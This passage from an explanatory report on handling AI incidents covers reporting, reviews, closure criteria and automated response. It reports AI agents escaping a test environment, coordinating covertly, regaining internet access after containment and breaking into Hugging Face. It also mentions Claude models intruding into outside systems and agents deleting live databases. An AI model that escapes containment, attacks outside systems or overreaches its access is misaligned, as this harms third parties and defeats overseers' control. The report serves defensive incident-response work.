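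The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The report could be short, describing what happened, the effects and the measures taken so far. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. It could later examine the system, look for the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack on an electricity grid. A developer finds that somebody has used its model to write deceptive emails to the grid operator's employees. It blocks the attacker and calls the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the operator and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later, with the incident contained, it starts to investigate how the attacker got past the model's safeguards.

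The strongest part of the proposal is how it divides the work between developers and government. A developer can close an attacker's account but cannot protect a power company, and a government agency can help with that. Ortega also points out that short reporting deadlines are normal in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms within 24 hours.

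Ortega's definition of an incident is more precise than the OECD's "could plausibly lead to" harm, but he acknowledges that it rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. He does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards withstand every attempt to get around them, each successful attempt is an incident, and a popular model might produce many in a day. The agency could then have the same trouble as the retailer's staff had with their 63 daily flags.

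The proposal also covers only publicly available systems. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026, including Claude models' intrusions into outside systems, happened during evaluations or internal use. Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases covering internal use, and those incidents are a good reason to require it.

Government-coordinated containment is harder to judge. Ortega's best precedent is the closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001, but the aviation authority already controlled that airspace and knew how to clear it. He leaves open whether an agency would have the technical skill to investigate AI systems. The US order on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows one way it can go wrong, since a restriction on foreign nationals ended in a suspension for everyone. An agency would probably do better to state what harm must stop and let the developer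 choose the measure. The developer should act before the agency replies, as it does in Ortega's example.

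## Reviewing the incident and deciding that it is closed

After the repaired refund agent passes its watch period, the retailer still has to establish why the fault happened, how well staff responded and what should change. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolution. Nelson and colleagues suggest a meeting as recovery is ending. The retailer's 30-day limit leaves time for a meeting in the first two weeks and then for the most important corrective actions.

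### The timeline and what people knew

The review starts with a timeline, which needs a separate column for what staff knew at each point.

| Time | What happened | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | An update that removes street addresses from customer records goes live, and wrong refunds begin | The update had passed its tests |
| 01:10 | A support employee closes a complaint about a missing refund as a bank delay | Most such complaints are bank delays |
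| 02:30 | The eighth flag within an hour sets off the alarm | About one such alarm in 48 is real |
| 03:20 | Staff find six wrong refunds among the ten they trace, and the duty manager declares an incident | A real fault is likely, but nobody knows the cause |
| 03:50 | The incident commander blocks all payments | The harm has stopped, but nobody suspects the update yet |

The complaint at 01:10 looks like a missed warning in hindsight, but the employee would have been right to close it on almost any other night, so a reprimand would achieve little. It is more useful to ask why nobody could see the complaint next to the monitor's flags.

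### Contributing causes

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a review method for a working system of AI agents. It covers 22 failures from April to June 2026 that went unnoticed for a time because every automated indicator looked normal. Each review had to identify three causes:

- The trigger is the event that started the failure. For the refund agent, it was the update that removed the addresses.
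- The amplifier is the design flaw that spread it. The payment tool accepted any account, so each mix-up became a payment.
- The concealer is whatever was missing that would have revealed the failure. The retailer had no release test with similar names.

Reviewers also had to explain why the failure happened when it did and not earlier. The agent had always relied on addresses to tell similar names apart, but this did no harm until the addresses disappeared. The method requires reviewers to finish the analysis before anyone fixes anything, which is sensible only if somebody has already stopped the harm. The 22 cases can't show how common concealers are, because the study included only failures that had gone unnoticed.

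*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors such as design choices, contextual factors such as the information an agent receives, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. "The agent confused two customers" is a cognitive error, and a review that stopped there would only describe the fault.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to ask for all three kinds of cause and to look at the people involved. It treats aviation as the standard because aviation investigators trace technical failures back to organisational decisions, such as those about maintenance schedules and training. Investigators following that standard at the retailer would ask why an engineer could shorten the customer records without telling the team that runs the refund agent.

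### The response and the corrective actions

The review should assess the response separately from the fault. In this timeline, detection took 150 minutes, confirmation 50 and containment 30, which at $400 an hour cost about $1,000, $333 and $200. Faster containment could therefore have saved at most $200, while a payment tool that rejected unfamiliar accounts would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

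Each corrective action needs an owner, a date and a test that could fail.

| Action | Owner | Due | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the payment tool reject accounts that did not pay for the order, unless an employee approves | Payments lead | Day 14 | Attempted payments to other accounts fail |
| Add customers with similar names to the release tests | Engineering lead | Day 7 | The faulty version fails the new tests |
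| Require the refund team's approval for changes to customer records | Database owner | Day 21 | A trial change without approval does not go live |
| Count complaints together with flags | Support manager | Day 21 | A replay of that night sets off the alarm before 02:30 |

The engineers should run the second test before anyone retires the faulty version, because the test needs that version. An action such as "remind staff to be careful" has no test, so nobody could tell whether it had worked. Nelson and colleagues also recommend tracking the status and expected time frame of every assigned action.

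### Blameless review and independent investigation

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends blameless reviews, which look for weaknesses in the system instead of culprits. The main argument for them is that the people who made a mistake usually know the most about it. The engineer who shortened the customer records can explain why the change looked harmless, but she has little reason to do so if she might lose her job for it. An internal review is quick and its members know the system, but the company is investigating itself. The retailer's reviewers may find it easier to report a missing test than to report that their own managers cut the time for testing.

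An independent investigator can examine factors beyond the company. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports on two crashes in which Ford cars with BlueCruise, a partly automated driving system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to the crashes. It also criticised gaps in federal regulation and Ford's driver monitoring, which missed glances away from the road. It made recommendations to Ford and the regulators.

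Ford replied that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures. Ford and the NTSB can both be right, because a system can work as designed and still allow drivers to look away. A manufacturer reviewing its own system could easily have stopped once it found no defect. But the NTSB reached its findings two years after the crashes. Outside investigators also need crash data even more than insiders do, and no federal rule requires such systems to record it.

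*Beyond Training* (2026) reports Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU AI Act's reporting system should follow aviation in separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. The first change would also help internal reviews, since companies write less candidly when they expect what they write to be used in court. *Beyond Training* treats aviation as only a partial guide for AI.

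A blameless internal review is probably enough for the refund fault. If someone had died, or the company's conduct were in dispute, an outside body should investigate as well, as METR did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The internal review should still go ahead at once, because other systems may have the same fault.

### When an incident is over

People may say that an incident is over when any one of five statements is true.

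| Statement | What makes it true for the refund agent | What may still be unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has stopped | No suspect instance can pay refunds | Customers are still missing money |
| Service is restored | Customers receive refunds again, perhaps through an older version | Nobody knows the cause |
| The cause is gone | The repaired version has passed its tests | Other weaknesses that contributed |
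| The review is complete | Reviewers have agreed on the causes and the actions | The actions themselves |
| The incident is closed | A named person has confirmed that no work remains, or has accepted the remaining risk | Only a risk that somebody has accepted |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date without defining it. It could mean the day the harm stopped, the day the company remedied it or the day the company fixed the system. Under NIST's framework, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *RC.RP-06*, organisations should write an after-action report and declare the end of recovery once their criteria are met. That declaration can come well before closure, because corrective actions may take weeks longer.

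The retailer's service owner closes the refund incident only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The watch period has ended on its stated conditions.
2. No affected system is still in quarantine.
3. Every affected customer has the money back, or the record explains why not.
4. Every reporting duty is finished.
5. Every corrective action has passed its test, or a named person has accepted the remaining risk until a stated date.
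6. Every temporary measure, such as an emergency filter, has ended or has become permanent with an owner.
7. The record describes the repair in statements that later evidence could contradict.

An incident can close with several outcomes, and not every condition applies to each of them.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | An approved version has completed its watch period | The exact version and the evidence for it |
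| Retired | The agent will not return | Who does its work now, and proof that its credentials no longer function |
| False alarm | A specific innocent explanation fits the payment log | The explanation and the relevant part of the log |
| Merged | Another open record covers the same incident | A link to that record, which takes over the evidence, the list of customers and the earliest deadlines |
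| Risk accepted until a named date | The retailer chooses to live with a remaining fault for a time | Who accepted the risk, which protections stay on and what happens on that date |

If two teams each merge their record into the other's, no open record remains. The software should therefore allow a merge only into a record that is open and has not itself been merged.

Whoever accepts a risk for a limited time should also specify what happens if nobody has made a new decision when that time ends. Suppose the repaired agent still confuses a father and son who share a name and an address. The service owner accepts this risk until 30 June, provided that an employee approves any refund to either man. If nobody has made a new decision by then, employees take over those refunds completely.

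### Closed alerts and excessive authority

Even a correct closure can leave the danger in place. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe how this happens with coding agents. (A CVE is a public reference number for a flaw in a particular software product.)

In one example, three developers on a team had turned off human approval of each agent command because it slowed them down. Their working environments also contained credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table. In both cases the developer had just created the table for temporary use and meant to rebuild it, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm.

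A reviewer could correctly close an alert about either command. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a temporary table from a critical one, and another task could have led an agent to delete something important. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had the same kind of excessive authority.

Salomon and colleagues call this kind of standing weakness an agentic posture vulnerability. It has four features. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event, it applies to tasks that people expect the agent to do, and the agent can cause a serious effect. Finally, that effect goes beyond what the agent is supposed to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace it. They propose a five-step lifecycle for the weakness, separate from the handling of individual alerts:

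1. Discover and validate. Staff combine the agents' settings, credentials and logs, and confirm that the agents can really delete live tables.
2. Scope and assign. They list every affected developer, agent, credential and database, record how long the exposure has lasted, and name an owner.
3. Decide. The organisation removes the risk, reduces it, or accepts it for a fixed period with a named risk owner and a review date.
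4. Change the posture. In the example, agents would get read-only access to live databases by default and temporary extra access for particular tasks. Changing or deleting a live table would need separate authorisation.
5. Verify closure. Staff retest every affected set-up and confirm that the live database refuses the deletion or requires an independent check.

Closure is verified when evidence shows, for everything affected, that the agent can no longer cause the serious effect, can cause only a narrower one, or must pass a reliable check first. An explicit decision to accept the risk also counts. A lack of new DROP TABLE alerts is not enough, because the same agent could empty a table with a different command. A new alert rule alone is not a repair, because it doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do.

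The evidence for this lifecycle is limited. The three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they cannot release the records behind their one example. They predict that their method would produce more verified closures and fewer recurrences than alert handling alone, but they have not tested this. They also concede that it is hard to list an agent's full authority if the agent can discover new tools and credentials as it works.

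The distinction is still useful for the retailer because, if engineers only restored the street addresses, the retailer could close the incident as repaired while the agent could still pay any account. The retailer should keep a separate record of the agent's excessive authority until the payment tool rejects unfamiliar accounts in a test.

### One incident or two

Suppose an agent issues wrong refunds for three days, works normally for 19 days, and then issues wrong refunds for another three. The company can record this as two incidents of 3 days each or one of 25 days. If it had ten other three-day incidents that year, the average incident length is 3 days over 12 incidents or 5 days over 11. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the average low will prefer to count two incidents, while one who has to reduce the number of incidents will prefer to count one.

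Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The retailer can reduce the incentive by also reporting the days of harm. There were six days of harm under either way of counting, with about 720 wrong refunds worth $57,600.

Under the retailer's rules, the incident would still be in review when the refunds went wrong again, so it would return to "declared". Once a record has closed, the retailer needs a rule for when to reopen it. It could reopen the old record if the new harm proves that at least one statement in the closing record was false, and otherwise open a new record and link the two. The table applies this rule to two causes that look identical to customers.

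| | The addresses disappear again | Account numbers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A nightly job restores the shortened customer records | A data import gives some customers another person's account number |
| What the payment log shows | The agent chose the wrong customer | The agent chose the right customer and used the number on file |
| "The agent receives a street address with every customer record" | False | Still true |
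| Decision | Reopen the old incident | Open a new one and link it |

If the closing record also stated that the payment tool rejects accounts that did not pay for the order, the retailer should instead reopen the old incident when refunds go to wrong account numbers, because that safeguard must have failed for the money to leave. The rule therefore depends on how well the closing statements are written. "The issue is resolved" is too vague to test, and "no refund will ever go wrong again" is so broad that the retailer would have to reopen the incident almost every day.

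Staff won't know the cause when the first new complaint arrives. The duty manager should reopen the old record provisionally if the symptoms match, have the payments stopped, and move the case to a new record later if the cause turns out to be different. This gives staff immediate access to the earlier evidence, but it may make them too ready to blame the old fault.

In Waymo's driverless taxis, a symptom returned after a repair. Waymo had found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed that the cars now did better than human drivers. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the school district in Austin, Texas, as saying that an incident on 1 December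 proved otherwise.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB later began investigating incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

Whether this was one incident or several depends partly on what Waymo claimed to have fixed. A further violation would disprove a claim that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses, but not a claim that they do better than human drivers on average. Waymo told Carrier Management (2026) that there had been no collisions and that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. Waymo was describing a rate, while the district was objecting to individual events, any of which could have injured a child.

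### How common a type of harm is

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, also describe a lifecycle, but theirs follows a type of harm across society. It has six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, although cases may exist.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than the use of the technology.
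4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and countermeasures have not noticeably lowered it.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue at a lower rate and do less harm.
6. Rare and mitigated: cases are infrequent and mild, and controls are working.

A type of harm can stay in the fourth phase even if every organisation closes every case. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have one refund incident a year and close it after 55 days. The average number open at any time is the rate of new incidents multiplied by how long each stays open, or 1,000 × 55/365, which is about 150. If the retailers closed incidents in half the time, about 75 would be open, but there would still be 1,000 new incidents a year. The number of new incidents falls only if retailers prevent them, for example by learning from one another's reviews.

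The phases depend on incident rates, because a count also rises when more people use a technology. If the number of retailers with refund agents doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and their yearly incidents rose from 1,000 to 1,500, the rate per retailer would fall by a quarter.

Reliable incident rates are scarce. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision and the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports. The monthly numbers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers used each source to assign a phase to each month, the two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They conclude that experts who know the technology should decide the phase and use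 the incident data as one input.

Their other case is deepfakes, for which no mandatory reports exist. They studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted for media attention and for the availability of deepfake software. They estimated availability from the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, although popularity is a weak measure of how often people use the software to deceive. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, which they call endemic and unmitigated. Their six-phase rules classed this period as mitigated, but they judged the more cautious label to be better because no intervention had been shown to lower the risk in a lasting way.

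Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference between the self-driving car and deepfake cases to who can act. Uber was able to suspend its self-driving cars immediately after a fatal crash in 2018 because it controlled the fleet. Nobody can recall deepfake software that people have copied thousands of times. A bank can refund a customer who lost money to a cloned voice and correctly close the case, but the scammer can use the same software again the next day.

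## Letting software carry out the response

In the refund incident, people took 80 minutes to confirm the fault and block the payments, and the agent misdirected about $533 in that time. Software could do the same work much faster, and sometimes that speed is necessary. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Hammar and colleagues note that in a ransomware attack, a delay of a few minutes may let the malicious program encrypt systems or spread to others. But an automatic stop can interrupt a healthy agent, and an automatic repair can make things worse.

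### When an automatic stop pays

Suppose the retailer's monitor blocks all payments whenever its alarm goes off. In a real fault, this saves up to $533. But the rule of eight flags within an hour also produces 47 false alarms a year, and each would halt refunds for the 50 minutes staff need to trace ten refunds. At $125 an hour, that costs about $4,900 a year. With one real fault a year, the automatic stop costs about nine times what it saves.

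But if the fault could also destroy the customer records, the average harm rises to $10,400 an hour. The 80 minutes then cost nearly $14,000, and the automatic stop is clearly worth having.

Two other steps are worth automating even for the refund agent. Software could block the payments as soon as the duty manager declares the incident, which would save 30 minutes, or $200. It could also trace the flagged refunds by comparing each payment with its order. Tracing only reads records, so a mistake there moves no money. *AOI* (2026), a design for agents that look after cloud services, also separates read-only work from making changes. One component diagnoses problems, and another makes changes through a controlled gate.

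### AIR and the copied file

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, automate much more of the lifecycle. Their framework, short for Agent Incident Response, makes an agent respond to its own incidents while it works. Each of its rules has three parts:

- The trigger names a tool. AIR considers a rule only after the agent has used that tool.
- The check describes an incident in ordinary language.
- The remedy describes how to stop the harm and restore a safe condition.

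In one example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project directory and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies some system files, including the list of user accounts, into a temporary folder. Neither the request nor the agent's plan looks dangerous, but the copies are now unprotected. AIR handles this in five steps.

1. The agent runs the copy command with its Python tool. This triggers a rule about sensitive files.
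2. The agent inspects the folder, the result of its last action and some of the recent context. It concludes that a sensitive file is in an unprotected directory.
3. It deletes the copy, then confirms that no other sensitive files remain exposed. It uses its ordinary tools for both.
4. AIR ends the original task, because the task is already compromised.
5. The agent writes a new rule, called a guardrail, against plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. In later tasks, AIR compares each plan with this rule and blocks a matching action before any tool runs.

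AIR checks for an incident only after the tool has finished, so it could not have prevented a first deletion of PocketOS's database. The copied file would also stay exposed for about 17 seconds, based on the coding agent's average times. If another program read the file in that time, deleting the copy would not help. Deleting the copy also destroys evidence, so the retailer would want to make a protected copy and a log entry first.

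Xiao and colleagues call the last step eradication, but the guardrail, like a filter, leaves the cause in place. It is also broader than the incident. It would not affect ordinary project files, as they point out, but it could block copying a harmless system file that the configuration report needs.

### Results with three kinds of agent

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only the tasks where the agent caused an incident. The table adds up their results across all risk categories.

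| | Code | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Recurrence prevented | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| False alarms on safe tasks | Not reported | 0 of 50 | 0 of 35 |
| Average time to check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Average time to contain and recover | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
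| Average time to write a guardrail | 49 s | 94 s | 36 s |
| Extra run time on safe tasks | Not reported | 44% | 40% |

The repair rate for code looks perfect because Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 categories, which contain 445 of the 567 incidents. Their reason is that the incidents are irreversible. That is fair for a file that was deleted or posted online, but some of the other categories, such as code with a faulty search pattern, look easy enough to repair.

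People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The results for at least one category are hard to interpret. For code that lacked a default case, the coding agent's table lists 30 incidents, 19 detections and 25 prevented recurrences, although AIR is supposed to write a guardrail only after it detects an incident. Xiao and colleagues say detection was low because the agent often failed to produce the bug, but in that case those tasks should not have counted as incidents.

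The absence of false alarms is encouraging, and the household test was fair. For instance, it paired a fork in a microwave with a potato in a microwave, so AIR could not succeed by treating every microwave as a hazard. But 50 tasks without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, with 95% confidence, and that rate would interrupt about 350 refunds a day at the retailer. The browser result is weaker evidence because the agent completed only 8 of the 35 safe tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the step that would trigger a rule.

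To reduce the delay on safe tasks, Xiao and colleagues suggest running a check only when the code contains a risky command, or having a smaller, faster model check each step in parallel. The first option would add little overhead, but it would miss any dangerous command that wasn't on the list of risky commands.

A more basic limitation is that Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on the same risks whose descriptions they had used to write the rules. The results therefore show how well AIR handles foreseen dangers, but the retailer's engineers had not foreseen that shorter customer records would make the agent mix up customers.

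Having GPT-5 write the rules would save work, but it lowered detection to 85% for code, 96% for household tasks and 89% for the browser. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other metal objects. Others were so broad they could cause false alarms. Some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct these rules.

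In a test of AIR without written remedies, the agent had to work out its own. Successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for household tasks and from 98% to 77% for the browser, and the response took about 30% longer. The browser figure may exaggerate the difference, because the 98% represents 43 repairs among the 44 incidents that AIR detected. Among all 47 incidents, it would be 91%. A written remedy still seems to help, probably because the agent does not have to reconstruct what went wrong before acting.

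The guardrails had a larger effect. Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine guardrails after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54, 6, 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8, 1, 0 | 6 |

A few guardrails covered many related tasks. But a guardrail that blocked nearly everything would also have produced these numbers, and the experiment did not measure how many safe plans the new guardrails stopped.

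### An agent that judges its own mistake

With AIR, the agent that caused an incident also decides whether it counts as one and then repairs it. This can work when the agent was careless, since a direct question about sensitive files may make it notice what it overlooked. It works less well when the agent has misunderstood something.

Suppose the retailer writes an AIR rule, triggered by the payment tool, that checks whether money went to someone other than the customer who placed the order. After a wrong refund, the agent reads the same shortened records, confuses the same two customers and finds nothing wrong. Even if it notices the error, it may try to recover the money from the wrong person.

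Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons. They suggest that the agent report its confidence, so that AIR can pass doubtful cases to a person or a second check. This would help with cases that are difficult for the agent, but the refund agent would probably report confidence that it had paid the right customer.

A better test of confidence compares the agent's proposal with something other than the agent's own assessment. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) describe a planner that checks each proposed action against the system's constraints and against predictions of the action's effects. If consistency falls below a threshold, the planner abstains and collects outside feedback, for example by trying the action in a digital twin, a working copy of the system made for tests. They prove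 that adjusting the threshold controls the risk of useless actions.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) also uses a twin to verify commands before they run, and reports a recovery rate of about 90% in three attack scenarios. A twin can expose a command that fails, but it helps less when the planner's assessment of the attacker's actions is wrong, a problem the paper leaves to future work. For the refund agent, the simplest outside check is a separate program that compares the account number with the original order.

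### Six conditions that never turn back

AIR reacts to one action at a time. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that plans a whole recovery from a computer attack. The agent tracks the six objectives that Jiang and colleagues also use, from containment to restoration, and treats each as either met or not met.

The agent cannot observe these conditions directly, so a fairly small language model estimates them from logs and alerts. The model then proposes three possible actions. For each one it simulates three complete recoveries, up to the point where all six conditions are true, and averages their costs:

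estimated cost of an action = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃) / 3

The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate and compares the alerts that follow with those it predicted. If they differ a lot, the agent uses GPT-5.2 to improve its guess about the attacker's methods, then plans again.

The instructions for estimating the six conditions allow each one to change from false to true but never back. This makes planning much simpler. There are only 64 possible combinations, and every effective action moves the incident closer to the end. A simulated recovery can stall, but it can't return to an earlier state, and it needs at most six effective actions.

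This simplification causes problems when containment fails after the agent has marked it complete. Suppose the agent disconnects an infected server and marks the attack as contained. An hour later, an alert shows a second server contacting the same attacker. The agent can revise its guess about the attacker's methods, but it cannot mark the attack as uncontained. It is also instructed to choose actions that make a false condition true and to avoid actions that change nothing. Disconnecting the second server would therefore look like a wasted step, and the agent stops once all six conditions are true.

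On 17,600 test examples, the model predicted all six conditions correctly 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in five predictions is still about 10%, and a condition wrongly marked as true early on stays marked that way.

The rule also makes plans look shorter than they are. Suppose each of six steps succeeds with probability *q*, and a failure sends the team back to the start. The average number of steps is

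(1 − *q*⁶) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*⁶).

If a response needs six successful steps in a row and any failure sends it back to the start, it takes an average of 8.8 steps when each has a 90% chance of success, and 14 when each has an 80% chance. A planner that ignores setbacks may therefore choose a quick, fragile containment measure over a slower one that lasts.

Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with leading general-purpose models. But they measured time by counting actions, adding a penalty for unnecessary ones and assigning a fixed value of 20 to a failed recovery. GPT-5.2 judged the actions, even though it also helps the agent revise its guesses. Most test cases needed only about five actions, which left little room for a setback.

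The agent took an average of 20 minutes of real time to produce a five-action plan. The simulations would take even longer if conditions could become false again, and they would need a limit to keep them from looping forever. The extra time is acceptable if a simple automatic measure has already stopped the harm. Whatever the planner does, separate software should keep testing whether containment holds, as the retailer does with its daily test payments.

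### Finding a fault and repairing it

Software is generally better at finding a problem than at fixing it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on three live web applications with simulated customers. The test introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, and each method could read the alerts and act every two minutes. The best method linked 78% of the faults to the right alerts and found the cause of 49%. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average before the test removed them.

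A fixed set of instructions without any language model came second overall. Some agents made the service worse, and one caused 50% more disruption to users than doing nothing. In one case, a coding agent identified the faulty service but tried two useless changes before restoring the earlier version, which was the right fix but came too late.

This test was deliberately hard. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and Tian and colleagues kept every run below $8, so stronger models with more time may do better. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which the best agents fixed up to 78.5% of faults when the faults came one at a time and the agents knew there was an incident.

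Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without the time pressure in *SecRespond*. They gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised computers, along with the security alerts. Every model scored higher on finding problems than on planning repairs, and none found and resolved every problem on any of the ten computers. The models tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. An incident closed as soon as such a model marked it "fixed" would be closed too early.

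### Who may approve each move

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and computer systems, describes the main danger as a wrong change at the wrong time. It recommends that the agent propose actions while the surrounding system decides what to permit and when. It separates low-risk from high-risk actions. For example, moving visitors to an identical web server is usually low-risk, while the safety of a rollback may depend on how several components fit together.

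The retailer can apply this to every move in its incident record. Software may restrict the agent without a person's approval, but only a person may give the agent more freedom or declare that work is finished.

| Move | What software may do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected → declared | Trace flagged refunds; declare the incident if the deadline passes | Decide before then, and name the incident commander |
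| Suspected → false alarm | Gather the payment log and suggest an explanation | Two people accept or reject it |
| Declared → contained | Block payments at once and test the block | Confirm that the harm has stopped; approve any measure that would destroy evidence |
| Contained → under repair | Copy the suspect version, memory and logs | Confirm that the copies are complete |
| Under repair → under verification | Suggest causes and draft repairs on a copy | Choose one version and explain the likely cause |
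| Under verification → under repair | Send a failed version back | Nothing |
| Under verification → restored under watch | Run the tests and count the results | An independent tester reports, and the service owner approves |
| Restored under watch → in review | Count mistakes; cut permissions if they exceed the limit | Confirm that the watch met its conditions |
| In review → closed | List unfinished work and refuse closure while any remains | Close the incident or accept the remaining risk |
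| Any later open state → declared | Return the incident and block payments when the same fault reappears | Choose the next measure |
| Closed or false alarm → reopened | Search for matching complaints and reopen the record provisionally | Confirm the match or open a new record |
| Reopened → declared | Mark earlier approvals as expired; declare the incident if the deadline passes | Decide before then |

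The software in the middle column has to run separately from the refund agent, with its own credentials and access to the orders. Otherwise, a fault in the agent could also disable the response. The block on payments should be a fixed command that staff have already tested, because a language model that has to work out how to stop the payments may choose the wrong method.

The retailer could also let software write guardrails, as AIR does. A new guardrail would take effect immediately, since it only restricts the agent. Within a day, the engineering lead would replay 6,000 ordinary requests against it and count the legitimate refunds it blocks. If it blocks too many, she could narrow it.

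## A case worked through: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered a week later that its own agents were responsible.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents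 involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each company knew

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column applies the retailer's states to OpenAI's side of the incident. OpenAI did not use these terms.

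| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew | State at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another notes on a shared internal service and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team sees examples of both | Suspected |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop | Suspected |
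| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the shared service offline | Responders know that agents had taken control of the service | Declared, then contained |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI has closed the weakness it knows about | Restored, with no reported watch period |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | OpenAI does not notice | Treated as restored |
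| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder and cuts off its access | Treated as restored |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It knows that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model or whose | Treated as restored |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wants to know whether its own data is affected | Treated as restored |
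| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations | OpenAI knows that its agents are misbehaving in its own systems | Declared |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | Both learn that they are probably investigating the same attack | Declared, with containment under way |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | It finds another running version on 29 July | Contained |
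| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training models meant for release | It is still strengthening its safeguards | Under repair |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports | OpenAI acknowledges the early warnings | In review, with repairs unfinished |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | Other work still awaits upgrades | Partly restored |

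Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* gives the date of the August announcement, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives the restart date.

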